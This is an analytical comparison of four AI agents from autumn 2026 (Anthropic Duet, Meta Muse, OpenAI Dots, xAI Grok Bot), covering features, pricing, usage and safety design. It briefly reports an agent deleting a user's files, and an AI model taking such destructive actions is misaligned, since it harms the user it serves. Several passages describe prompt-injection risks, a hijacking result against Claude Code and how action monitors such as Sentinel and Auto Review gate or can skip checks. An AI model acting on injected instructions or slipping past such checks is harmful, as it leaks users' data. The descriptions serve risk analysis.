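Before the launch, Anthropic's own red teams attacked Duet to find its weaknesses. The company also hired an outside firm for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. Duet is part of Anthropic's public bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws.

According to the Chinese summary, Anthropic tested Duet on normal tasks, on tasks with injected instructions and on attempts to make it exceed its authority. The outside testers had the source code, which could help them find flaws they might otherwise miss. Follow-up tests of the cloud browser and the login form were still under way on 26 October, five days after the preview opened, so early users may have typed real passwords into a form that the testers hadn't finished checking.

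There are no known published error rates or attack-success rates for Duet. The available figures come from other products and an older model, and they vary enormously with the test. Opus 4.7 resisted about 99.9% of single attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be working as designed. Neither figure is much help in predicting how well Duet would protect a studio owner's inbox. It would be more useful to know how often the leak classifier lets a client's account number through and how often it blocks an ordinary invoice.

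## Meta Muse: a consumer agent for shopping, travel and personal goals

Muse comes with many of the same safety promises as Duet, but Meta built it for far more people. Meta says it designed Muse for billions of people, with no technical experience required. Muse launched for adults in the United States, and by the end of September Canadians could use it too.

People can message Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares the chat to a text thread. Muse has a mascot called Jolly, but users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates.

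### Errands, bargains and long-term goals

Meta's examples come mostly from private life. Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party and remember the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta benefits from owning Instagram because the videos people save there reveal much more about what they like to eat, wear and do on holiday than an office inbox does.

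Meta says Muse can also negotiate a higher price for a car or a lower bill. It's hard to judge how well an agent negotiates, since someone whose internet bill falls by $10 a month can't tell whether a tougher negotiator would have saved $20. Negotiating also exposes the agent to messages from people whose interests conflict with its user's. To sell a car, Muse probably needs to know the lowest price the owner would accept, and a buyer may try to get Muse to reveal it.

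Other goals take months. The Associated Press gives a yearlong exercise plan and a new business as examples. The user tells Muse the goal, and Muse makes a plan, does what it can alone and checks with the user when something changes or it needs approval. If the user starts a new job with longer hours, Muse is supposed to adjust the exercise plan.

In an August essay, Zuckerberg described a future agent that would work around the clock on a person's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. Critics derided the essay as fantastical, but it still gives a fair idea of Meta's intended users. Career is only one of the six areas he listed, while nearly all of Anthropic's examples for Duet are about work.

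### Buying a Halloween costume

*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a promotional image in which Muse points out that Halloween is coming up and offers to order costumes. Suppose a father accepts, gives his daughter's size and says she wants to be an astronaut.

Muse opens the browser on its cloud computer and searches several shops. The father can see this browser, so he can look at the pictures of each costume himself. Duet's users couldn't do this at launch.

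Before Muse does anything online, a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the father. Loading a product page carries little risk, so Sentinel presumably allows it without asking. Paying is a sensitive action, so once Muse has found a costume, it stops and asks for his approval.

If the father agrees, Muse can pay through Link, the Stripe wallet that Duet also uses. Muse never receives the real card details. Link provides a virtual card that works only once, so a criminal who later steals its number from the shop's records can't use it.

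Link also covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Meta says Muse was the first AI agent to get these protections. If the costume is too small, the father may be able to return it without a fee. These protections are especially useful when an agent does the shopping, because it can misunderstand the order.

At the approval step, the father can easily check the costume against his request, but he would have to search the shops himself to learn whether Muse had passed over a better or cheaper one.

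Some businesses don't want agents. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them, so someone who uses Muse to book dinner could lose their account. Meta wants businesses to have their own agents. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that the company is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol. Muse could then ask a shop's agent for astronaut costumes in the right size without clicking through the shop's pages. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses fear losing their direct relationship with customers.

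### The secure machine and its gatekeeper

Every user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which also stores that person's data and passwords. No other user's agent can reach that machine. Muse can use the passwords to log in but can't read them, even when the user types them into the browser.

Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. If a malicious web page tricks Muse into trying to send the father's address to a stranger, the attempt still has to get past Sentinel. Users can also restrict Muse with permissions, such as letting it read email but not send it, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period.

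A read-only permission protects the user more reliably than judging each message separately, but private information can still leak in other ways. An agent that can read an inbox and fill in web forms could type part of a private email into a form, and Sentinel would have to detect the problem. Meta describes Sentinel as an agent itself, so it can presumably misjudge actions too. The launch announcement gives no error rate for it.

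Constantin calls the design more considered than the usual launch-day assurances. Meta also claimed that no other agent had such protections. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced broadly similar protections for Duet, including hidden passwords and separate programs that check what the agent is about to do.

Both companies also worry about approval fatigue. Axios reports that Muse limits it by going ahead with low-risk tasks the user has already authorised. An example of the risks of AI agents comes from a Meta employee, Summer Yue, who wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

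### A free agent that sellers are meant to pay for

Muse is free for most uses. Meta's announcement mentions subscriptions but not their prices. Axios reported two paid tiers, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover computing costs.

Meta plans to take a cut of transactions and expects businesses to pay it. On the company's 21 October earnings call (*Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026), Zuckerberg said he expects Muse to bring in even more this way than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps earn from each American who uses Muse.

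Zuckerberg did not give a rate for the fee when he outlined the plan. If it were 3%, Meta would earn $6 on a $200 order and would need 50 such orders a year from one person to earn $300.

The fee also gives Meta a financial interest in what Muse buys. The father wants the best costume for his money, while Meta would earn more if he bought a more expensive one, or bought from a shop that pays the fee. Nothing suggests that Muse favours these shops. But Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover, and the father has no easy way to check what Muse left out.

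Muse costs Meta a lot to run. Zuckerberg called it very compute-intensive and predicted that Meta would make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, he said, the company's core business would let it keep expanding Muse. That business is mostly advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter.

### The promise to keep conversations away from advertising

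Meta says it keeps people's conversations with Muse, and the data on the virtual machine, out of its advertising systems. Muse shows no ads. The promise matters more from Meta than from most companies, because Meta makes its money by working out what people might buy, and people's use of a personal agent reveals this in great detail.

Constantin doubts the promise because it is only a policy. Meta could change it, and users can't check from outside whether the company is keeping it. Meta plans to address this with Muse Confidential VM, a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't read what is on it. The company promised this version by the end of 2026, and on 21 October Zuckerberg said it would follow soon.

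By default, Meta keeps conversations out of its advertising systems but may still train its AI on what people ask its models. Users can turn off this use for training.

Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that people will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps if they want it to improve the content and ads they see there. This doesn't break the promise if people choose it freely, but a lot will depend on how Meta asks. A button during setup offering better recommendations would probably attract far more people than a switch deep in a settings menu, and many of them might not realise they had agreed to more closely targeted ads.

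Advertisers might also learn about the order from the costume shop, which keeps its own record. Meta's promise doesn't cover what the shop does with that record.

### What ten million agents means

On 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Meta doesn't seem to have published newer figures.

"Set up" means that a person created an agent, so the total includes people who named their Muse, asked it one question and never came back. It doesn't show how many connected an inbox or trusted Muse with a payment, which would be better signs that they use it as an agent and not as another chatbot. The daily share is more informative, at roughly 2.5 million people.

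The number of people who use Muse depends on what counts as use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reports that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. Perhaps a million people a week, then, counted as users without asking for anything. Some of them may still have benefited, since a proactive agent that warns someone about a delayed flight is useful even if the person only reads the message. Others may have just opened an unwanted suggestion and closed it.

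Outside estimates also suggest that many people tried Muse and left. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that about 30% of new users in the United States were still using the app seven days later. Zuckerberg presented the early numbers as strong, at more than twice the starting level of Meta's social network Threads.

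Meta also promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. The download total therefore partly reflects Meta's marketing, and the share of people who keep using Muse is a better guide to whether they like it.

Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped, and their average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company had expected. A few expensive purchases, such as flights or laptops, could have raised the average even if most people bought groceries.

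These numbers don't necessarily conflict with a survey that Fortune reported, in which 72% of respondents said they wouldn't share card details with an agent and 31% said they would outsource their shopping to one. People who install Muse are probably more willing than average to let an agent shop, and even 31% of American adults would be a very large market. The question about card details also doesn't quite describe Muse, because Link hides the card from the agent. Some of the 72% might accept that arrangement if somebody explained it, though others may object to an agent spending their money at all.

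### Muse for Small Business

Meta also competed for small businesses, launching a version of Muse for them on 29 September, three weeks before Duet appeared. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduces this version as a personal agent that works in the background to help a small business reach its goals.

Muse for Small Business is the same agent with extra skills and connectors. Owners can link their Facebook Pages, Instagram business statistics and Meta advertising accounts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work*). Muse also connects to QuickBooks, Shopify, Slack, Stripe and the design program Canva. It works with more than a dozen outside tools in all, including Dropbox, Zoom and the project planner Asana (Foroudian, 2026, *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*).

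An owner can ask Muse for something specific, such as checking the accounts for unusual expenses, or set a broad goal such as "find new customers". Muse then works on the goal in several steps and reports as it goes. It can also flag emails that need a response and draft the replies, which is very close to what Anthropic promises for Duet. Meta says Muse doesn't publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval.

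The design studio owner with the unpaid invoice could therefore have used Muse before Duet existed. With access to the owner's email and QuickBooks, Muse would have the information it needs to find the missing payment and draft a reminder. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would do so unprompted and as well as Duet.

Meta's version differs in its emphasis on marketing, such as finding out which ads and posts work and drafting the next campaign. This suits a bakery that gets most of its customers through Instagram better than an accountant who gets them by recommendation. It also creates another conflict of interest, because Meta sells advertising. If an owner asks how to find new customers and Muse suggests spending more on Instagram ads, that may be good advice or may only benefit Meta. Muse has access to both the sales figures and the advertising account, so the owner could ask it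 to show whether earlier campaigns had paid for themselves.

### Muse and Duet compared

The table compares the two agents as their makers offered them in autumn 2026.

| | Muse | Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Adults in general, with extra skills for small businesses | Professionals and small business owners |
| Typical tasks | Shopping, travel, bills, personal goals | Morning brief, client email, documents, meeting preparation |
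| Where people use it | Own app, web, WhatsApp | Own app, web |
| Availability | United States and Canada | Waitlist for US subscribers on Pro and Max |
| Cost | Free for most uses, or $20 or $100 a month | Requires a paid Claude plan |

Muse and Duet differ most in personal use. Meta has made shopping a central part of Muse, with purchase protections and a browser that users can watch, while Anthropic concedes that Duet handles errands less well than work. Someone who mainly wants help planning holidays and buying birthday presents has little reason to wait for Duet.

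The choice is closer for small businesses. Duet has far more connectors, and it builds on months of Anthropic's work on spreadsheets, slides and other office documents. Muse has more information about a firm's Facebook and Instagram customers, and the firm's owner can try it today for free. Anthropic's customers pay for Duet through their subscriptions, so Anthropic has less reason than Meta to care which supplier or advertising platform they choose. That could matter to an owner who wants advice on where to spend money.

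Some people may use both, with Duet for clients and Muse for the family. Both agents would then read the same calendar, and either one could offer a free Thursday afternoon that the other had just promised to someone else.

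## OpenAI Dots: always-on agents for ChatGPT's higher-paying users

OpenAI first offered Dots to its best-paying customers, whereas Meta gave Muse away to almost anyone. When OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September, people with a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro to get one. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives Pro's starting price as $100 a month. The headline of the news item drawn from Platformer called Dots "work-focused". Anthropic aimed Duet at professionals three weeks later, so Duet is harder to distinguish from Dots than from Muse.

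### An agent in ChatGPT, Slack and Teams

Each user's agent, called a dot, appears as a fuzzy character that the user can name. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer and browser. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that users can open this computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. At launch, Duet's users couldn't watch its browser.

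With permission, a dot can also work on the user's own computer, which helps when a file is stored only there. Voorhees, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found this awkward because a dot could connect to only one Mac at a time. He has a desktop Mac and two Mac minis that run scripts. To switch the dot from his laptop to one of the minis while he was out, he had to log in to the mini remotely and authorise the dot from there. The studio owner probably has one computer, so wouldn't have this problem.

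People can type to a dot or call it in ChatGPT, or message it in Slack or Microsoft Teams. The dot keeps the project's context across these apps. The studio owner could plan a client's campaign with the dot in ChatGPT, then bring it into a Slack channel with two freelancers without explaining the campaign again. Anthropic splits this between Duet, for individuals, and Claude Tag, for companies that use Slack.

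A lot of office work involves several people. Reynar, writing on the blog of the software vendor this+that, gives the example of a supplier's email with a new renewal date, which has to reach the people who act on it. A personal agent may read the email and tell only its own user. A dot in the team's Slack is in the right place to pass the date on, but somebody still has to decide who should know.

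On the same day, OpenAI released Space, a shared file store inside ChatGPT with OpenAI's own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides. In *Vibe Check*, a review for the technology publication Every, Shipper (2026) writes that a dot edits Google Docs very slowly through its browser, while OpenAI's own documents don't have that delay. Anthropic promises the same kinds of files from Duet, so producing finished office work doesn't set Duet apart from Dots.

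### The invoice nobody had written

OpenAI's example of the forgotten invoice is harder than the studio's overdue one because OpenAI's early tester had never billed the publication. The studio's agent can find an invoice with a due date in the sent mail, but the tester's dot had to work out from something else that the publication owed him money. It might have found an editor's email accepting a piece for an agreed fee, then searched the sent mail for a matching invoice and found none.

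The dot ran this search without being asked, as part of its proactive research. Although that research is read-only, the dot could presumably write the invoice on its own cloud computer, because a new file there changes nothing in the tester's accounts. It then showed him the invoice and sent it once he approved.

The dot could easily have been wrong. Some publications pay without an invoice, and others have contributors submit invoices through a website, which may leave nothing in the sent mail. In either case the dot would have prepared an invoice that nobody needed. The tester would have known this and lost a few seconds.

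Read-only access gives an attacker less to exploit, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection from reaching the dot, which still reads the email that contains it. If the dot can't send mail during its search, hidden instructions can't make it forward the client list at that stage.

Duet offers the same service, though its ban on sending full bank account numbers might get in the way if the invoice showed one.

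### Rules for acting alone

Users have more say over when a dot must ask permission once it moves from searching to acting. They set their preferences through OpenAI's Custom Rules. The studio owner might want the dot to confirm meeting times by itself but ask before sending anything that mentions money.

A separate check called auto-review covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. According to Riley, a dot can't take such an action until it passes this check, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot over a safety concern. Duet's auto mode classifier does a similar job. OpenAI tells users to review important work because dots "can still make mistakes".

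Custom Rules could reduce approval fatigue. An owner who always agrees to meeting times gains little from reading forty requests to approve them, and may look more carefully at the other requests if there are fewer to read. But the owner makes the decision before seeing the message, so a rule written for regular clients might also apply to a stranger who wants a meeting to learn when the studio is empty.

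The two companies differ less on payments. Keverenge reports that users approve every purchase a dot makes, and Duet also requires approval every time. For ordinary messages, OpenAI gives users more say over when approval is needed, while Anthropic appears to rely on software to recognise which messages are sensitive enough to require it.

OpenAI is also more careful than Anthropic about existing connections. Voorhees's dot started with access only to its own computer and asked for each additional tool when a task required it, even if he had already connected that tool to ChatGPT. Users can therefore reconsider an old permission before the dot uses it, whereas Duet takes over existing connections.

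### What three journalists found

Outsiders have used Dots far more than Duet, and what they report includes the two abilities that Anthropic advertises most.

Shipper tested a dot for a few days before the launch and named it Boo. It sorted his incoming email and Slack requests so he could deal with them without opening his inbox, which is very close to Duet's main selling point. When he was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned him that the new time conflicted with an unread meeting request in Slack.

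Anthropic describes almost the same achievement in its story of the brand strategist whose client call fell just before her flight. Shipper's case is better evidence because he doesn't work for the agent's maker and he described what went wrong as well. Boo's task was arguably harder too, since the meeting was still only a request in an unread message and might not have been in Shipper's calendar.

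Shipper had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and Boo often couldn't connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. He and the dot also got confused about whether it should use its own computer, the browser in his main conversation or a separate conversation that it had started and was managing. Although the dot had already become the main way he used ChatGPT, he found it too buggy to recommend and advised most readers to wait a week or two.

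Dropped messages are a particular problem for a proactive agent because a user who doesn't receive a warning may assume there was nothing to report. When a chatbot doesn't answer a question, the user knows that something has failed.

Voorhees, who writes for the Apple-focused site MacStories, set up his dot at DevDay and used it more and more over the following days. He had a better experience with permissions than Shipper and thought the dot's early requests came at a natural pace. The two men may have used different versions, since Shipper tested his before the release. They may also have been judging different things, since a request can come at a sensible moment and still fail to give the dot the access it needs.

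By December, Ortiz, a sceptic who had rarely found a good use for an agent, had also changed her mind. She set up a dot on her phone, gave it no further instructions and began to get observations that "honestly amazed" her, though she gives no examples in her article.

These reports are favourable overall, but all three writers cover technology for a living and tolerate faults that might put off a busy accountant. None of them counted how often a dot flagged something useless or missed something important. The reports make it likely that Dots can do the kind of work Anthropic advertises for Duet, but they don't show which agent does it better, and nobody seems to have run both on the same inbox.

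### From $100 to $20 a month

OpenAI launched Dots for Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible markets, with a beta for Enterprise customers. At the same event, it introduced a $500 version of Pro with much more usage. ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) lists three Pro tiers, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, all of which included a dot.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Ortiz that the company had limited access because Dots need a lot of computing power, and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Anthropic also opened Duet to a limited group in order to learn, but on a cheaper plan. A $100 minimum restricts demand quickly, but it also means OpenAI learns mostly from people who already use AI heavily.

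Access then widened in several steps:

- **November:** OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan.
- **18 November:** Dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.
- **2 December:** OpenAI began adding Dots to Plus worldwide and to the Business Standard plan. It also extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

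OpenAI's own pages show that enterprise customers already had Dots switched on by default and can use it at no extra charge until 13 January 2027. Ortiz instead gives that date as when Dots will be switched on by default for them.

Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made the expansion possible. Dots were limited to higher-paying users for about two months and are now available to anyone on Plus or a higher plan. *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that the Free and Go plans still don't include one.

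The change also removed Duet's price advantage. Anthropic had included its Pro plan, which cost $20 a month in January, from the first day of the preview. For six weeks, an American freelancer who got through Duet's waitlist could use it for $240 a year, a fifth of the $1,200 charged for the cheapest personal plan with a dot. Since 2 December the entry prices have been about the same, and OpenAI is gradually giving Plus subscribers access without a waitlist.

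OpenAI also reached European consumers before Meta or Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). Ortiz attributes the earlier delay there to regulatory approval. The small firms that Januschewsky advises in the German-speaking countries can now try a dot, while Duet is still limited to the United States.

### The television that got cheaper

As OpenAI lowered the price, it also featured household tasks prominently in its marketing. Its 2 December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes everyday uses before work uses. A dot can notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, watch for apartments within a budget, or help rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event.

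Another of its examples shows why an agent that starts work unprompted is useful. Someone bought a television a few weeks ago, and the shop now sells it for $300 less. Few people check the price of something they already own, so the buyer would probably never find out. A dot with access to the inbox can find the receipt, see the lower price and read the shop's price-match policy. It then asks the buyer for approval and starts a refund request.

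Timing matters because shops that match prices often do so for only a limited period. If the dot succeeds, the refund is worth more than a year of Plus. But this is OpenAI's own example, and it doesn't show how often such refunds come up or how often shops agree to pay them.

People were already using Dots at home before this announcement. When Duet appeared in October, CBS News had already counted Dots among the agents popular with consumers, despite the $100 minimum and the headline about work. People don't keep a separate inbox for every part of their lives, so a dot that reads email for invoices will also find the receipt for a television.

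Duet has the tools to do much of this too, but OpenAI actively promotes errands, while Anthropic treats them as a weak point.

OpenAI has also tried to make errands easier with ChatGPT Wallet, which it released on 13 November to Pro subscribers in the United States who use Dots and extended to Plus in December. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase, while preserving the card's rewards and its protections in eligible disputes. Link already hid card details from Muse in September and from Duet in October, so the claim to be first can only be true of the combination of features.

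Shops also have to make sure that their websites don't block agents by accident and that their fraud systems treat agents' purchases as legitimate. Anthropic faces the same obstacle with Duet, and neither company can remove it alone.

Keverenge recommends Muse to people who only want an agent to watch eBay listings or flag missed emails, because it does both for free. She thinks Plus makes more sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT, because a dot can use what ChatGPT remembers about that work. Anthropic makes a similar offer to Claude's subscribers.

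### One dot per person

Individuals can't yet have a team of dots. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at the launch that people would soon be able to control several, but Voorhees could have only one. In December, OpenAI's help page still described one personal dot per person for Business Standard and Enterprise users.

By the end of a working day, Voorhees found it inconvenient to have his whole conversation with the dot in one long thread. He couldn't search it, so he had to scroll back to find something the dot had given him that morning. He wanted separate dots to keep work apart from private life and to follow several large projects at once. As a workaround, he moved big projects into separate threads in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and had the dot manage them.

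Duet also keeps everything in one running thread, so the same complaint applies to it. Voorhees suspects that OpenAI's reason is a shortage of servers. The company told him that Astra is capable enough for one dot to do everything, but OpenAI also plans to allow several. At the time, Dots, unlike Duet, didn't count towards a subscriber's usage, so a second dot would have added to OpenAI's costs without bringing in more money.

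OpenAI also previewed specialist agents for companies. An employer sets up each agent for a single job, with its own identity and login credentials. OpenAI had tested them on purchasing and invoice processing, and it first offered them through small trials in which its engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. Because a specialist agent works for the company, it doesn't need to use an employee's accounts and can keep running when that employee leaves.

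Duet offers no equivalent, since it serves one person through that person's own accounts. That makes little difference to a freelancer, who is both the employee and the company, but the owner of the café chain in Anthropic's demonstration might want one agent for the investor meeting and another, with no access to the investors' documents, to process 27 wrong delivery orders.

Dots therefore cover most of what Anthropic says Duet is for. They find forgotten invoices, prepare documents and sort a professional's messages, and OpenAI offered this three weeks before Duet appeared. Duet's narrower focus on work may still make it better at choosing what to show a busy owner, because an agent that also watches the price of televisions has more to report and more chances to interrupt.

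## xAI Grok Bot: AI teammates for office work

xAI released Grok Bot ten weeks before Anthropic opened Duet, and it too was mainly for office work. xAI built the early beta of 11 August with Cursor, which joined the company three days later and runs the bots in its cloud. The company's posts, first as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceXSI, call the agents "AI teammates", and The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* treated the launch as a sign of where AI companies would compete next.

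People can also use the bots for private errands. SpaceXSI's documentation mentions booking a dinner reservation alongside running a marketing campaign. But most of xAI's examples are company work, such as sales, recruiting, invoices and customer support.

### Several bots on one computer

A user creates a bot by giving it a name and a job, then messages it like a colleague. Duet and Dots give each person one agent, but xAI expects people to have several. SpaceXAI limited accounts to roughly 50 bots and group chats to six.

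The bots can pass work to one another. At xAI, an engineering bot reproduces a software bug, files a ticket and hands the repair to a debugging bot. In an example on the product page, SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot*, one bot notices three new invoices and asks another to compare them with the purchase orders, the company's records of what it agreed to buy. Two invoices match, and the second bot refers the third to an employee called Alex. This saves Alex from checking all three, provided the bots were right about the other two.

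All of a user's bots share one cloud computer, with the same files, browser sessions and logins, so one bot can pick up a job where another stopped. Each bot has its own screen, which lets several work at once. xAI keeps their memories separate because a legal bot may need the history of a dispute, while a finance bot may need years of accounts.

Although the bots have separate memories, Cursor warned users at the launch to treat any login or file on the computer as available to all their bots. A bot that handled the café owner's refunds could therefore open the investors' documents too. If a job needs its own computer and logins, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* advises giving that job a separate Cursor user.

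Having many bots also creates work for their owner. Some people at xAI have a "chief of staff" bot that manages the others. A writer at the agency Mostly Serious does most daily work through a chat with one such bot, because jumping between dozens of threads is tiring. This is close to Duet's single running thread, except that several specialist bots do the work.

### Routines learned by watching

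A user can teach a bot a job by asking it to follow along while they do it. The bot saves the steps as a routine and takes corrections. It then repeats the job on request, on a schedule or after an event such as a new message in a Slack channel. The design studio's owner could use this for a report she compiles every Friday.

A single demonstration covers only what happened that day. If every client had paid on time that week, the demonstration wouldn't have included how the owner deals with a late payer, so she would have to correct the bot the first time a client paid late.

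xAI encourages people to supervise their bots less over time. Its launch post quotes Bennett, an employee in sales, who showed a bot a workflow once and now says "I just fully trust it to run forever". Bennett no longer checks the results. The app's design also discourages constant checking. When xAI's designers gave the bots' computer more space on the screen, they found that it encouraged people to watch the work. They settled on an icon that turns purple while the computer is active, with a side panel for anyone who wants to look and a full-screen view for taking control.

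### Sales leads by morning

SpaceXSI's documentation suggests an overnight sales job as a good first task. A salesperson asks a bot to take this week's prospects from Salesforce, research the top five companies and have messages ready for approval by the next morning.

The bot first removes anyone already in a sequence, a planned series of sales messages, because they might otherwise receive two unrelated pitches from the firm in one week. It then researches the five companies on the web and searches the firm's Slack and databases for earlier dealings with them. It might find a news article about an office a prospect has just opened, or an old Slack message saying that a colleague spoke to the prospect's finance chief in the spring.

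Next, the bot finds people to contact and drafts a LinkedIn message and an email to each of them in the salesperson's style. SpaceXAI says the bot sends nothing without the user's approval.

The salesperson can judge the tone of ten drafts in a few minutes. Finding an outdated fact about a prospect takes longer because the salesperson has to repeat some of the research. The approval step therefore protects the firm better against rude emails than against inaccurate ones.

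This job starts with a request, whereas Duet sends messages unprompted. The salesperson can turn the job into a weekly routine, but still has to think of it and set it up.

When xAI first used Grok Bot in its own customer support, the bot handled tickets as if they were assigned to it but could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it made (SpaceXSI, 2026). The company says its newly combined support team has seen a 175% increase in tickets without adding staff, and that it might otherwise have hired 200 people. It also reports resolving tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each, compared with $1 to $4 for traditional AI support tools. These figures come from the company selling the product, and the 200 is a guess.

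### Plans and a separate allowance

At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use Grok Bot. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026) lists Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and the Teams plan at $120 per seat. On 21 August, xAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard Cursor Teams plan. Five days later it extended access to ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro subscribers, according to SpaceXSI. OpenAI took about two months to bring Dots to its cheaper plans.

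On 12 October, nine days before Duet appeared, xAI combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of the social network X in one subscription. Smith (2026), in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, writes that SpaceX wants customers to pay for all of these through a single SpaceX bill. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) prices the Premium plan at $30 a month and says that its benefits used to cost $90 across three subscriptions. Existing customers could keep their old plans. In late November, Grok Bot's product page also listed prices starting at $30, with larger plans at $100 and $200.

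Grok Bot has a weekly usage allowance separate from those for Grok and Cursor, whereas Duet shares its usage limits with the rest of Claude. The $100 plan includes 3.5 times as much Grok Bot usage as Premium. The $200 plan includes 12 times as much as Premium for less than seven times the price, so it is much better value for people who use bots heavily.

Beyond the weekly allowance, xAI charges by the token, a short piece of text. Someone who runs many overnight routines could pay well over the plan's price.

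Companies got their own version on 3 September. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) offered existing enterprise customers two free weeks and let them invite employees without a seat. Administrators can limit which websites the bots' computers reach and keep records of what the bots do.

Enterprise customers also have more control over approvals. A separate model called Auto Review checks sensitive actions and decides whether the bot must ask the user for approval. Individual users can turn Auto Review off unless an Enterprise administrator uses a setting that prevents it. Without that setting, shared bots skip the check in chats where nobody can answer an approval request. The Teams plan doesn't include the setting, so a small firm on that plan should be careful about what it lets a shared bot do.

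### Version 1.0

Grok Bot left beta on 2 November, twelve days after Anthropic opened Duet's preview. Version 1.0 focused on shared bots, which xAI had introduced on 28 September in SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026). A team gives a shared bot the files, instructions and apps it needs for a job. Each person can talk to it privately, or the team can invite it to a Slack channel where everyone sees its answers.

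The new version made sharing more flexible and added support for Microsoft Teams and video calls. In a Google Meet, Zoom or Teams call, a bot listens, writes in the chat when it can help and follows up afterwards. Ten days later, Anthropic launched Claude Meetings, a separate product from Duet that worked only with Google Meet.

SpaceXSI also says that bots can now follow up on unfinished tasks and anticipate what a team needs next. On the product page, a sales bot reports at 8:02 a.m. that four accounts renew next month. It has already checked their product usage and drafted proposals. This is very similar to the $410,000 renewal in Duet's morning brief. In both cases, the agent starts work before anyone asks.

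xAI probably didn't add this in response to Duet, since the company had said in August that bots would become more proactive as they learned their users' habits.

### First impressions and missing user numbers

Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* inferred from posts on X that xAI had given selected people early access to Grok Bot and, unsurprisingly, received glowing reviews.

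Other users' accounts suggest that it can handle simple jobs. In debbie.codes' *Grok Bot Just Dropped and I Had to Try It*, a developer describes a bot that posted to LinkedIn. A user writing for Latent Space connected Grok Bot to Freshdesk, a customer support program, by logging in through a browser, then set up a bot to check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. Both accounts are first impressions and give no error rate. There seems to be no independent test of how often the bots make mistakes or overlook something urgent.

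xAI doesn't seem to have published a number of users either. In September it said that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot, including Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan, and that the heaviest use was outside engineering. The same post refers to "millions" of bots, but the word is in square brackets and looks like a placeholder that someone forgot to replace. Even a reliable count of bots would be a poor guide to the number of people, since one person can create dozens.

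### Grok Bot and Duet compared

Anthropic and xAI both aim their agents at work and sell them to existing subscribers. The main difference is that Duet works for one person, while a whole team can share a Grok bot. Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* describes a single-player agent as an extension of its user, which fits Duet, and a multiplayer agent as one with its own identity and memory.

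A shared Grok bot can work in private chats and Slack channels. In a private chat, it usually works on the user's cloud computer and asks before using their accounts. In a Slack channel, it uses its own computer. Any files the bot's owner adds are available in every teammate's chat, so a design firm could add a price list to keep quotes consistent but should leave out salary records.

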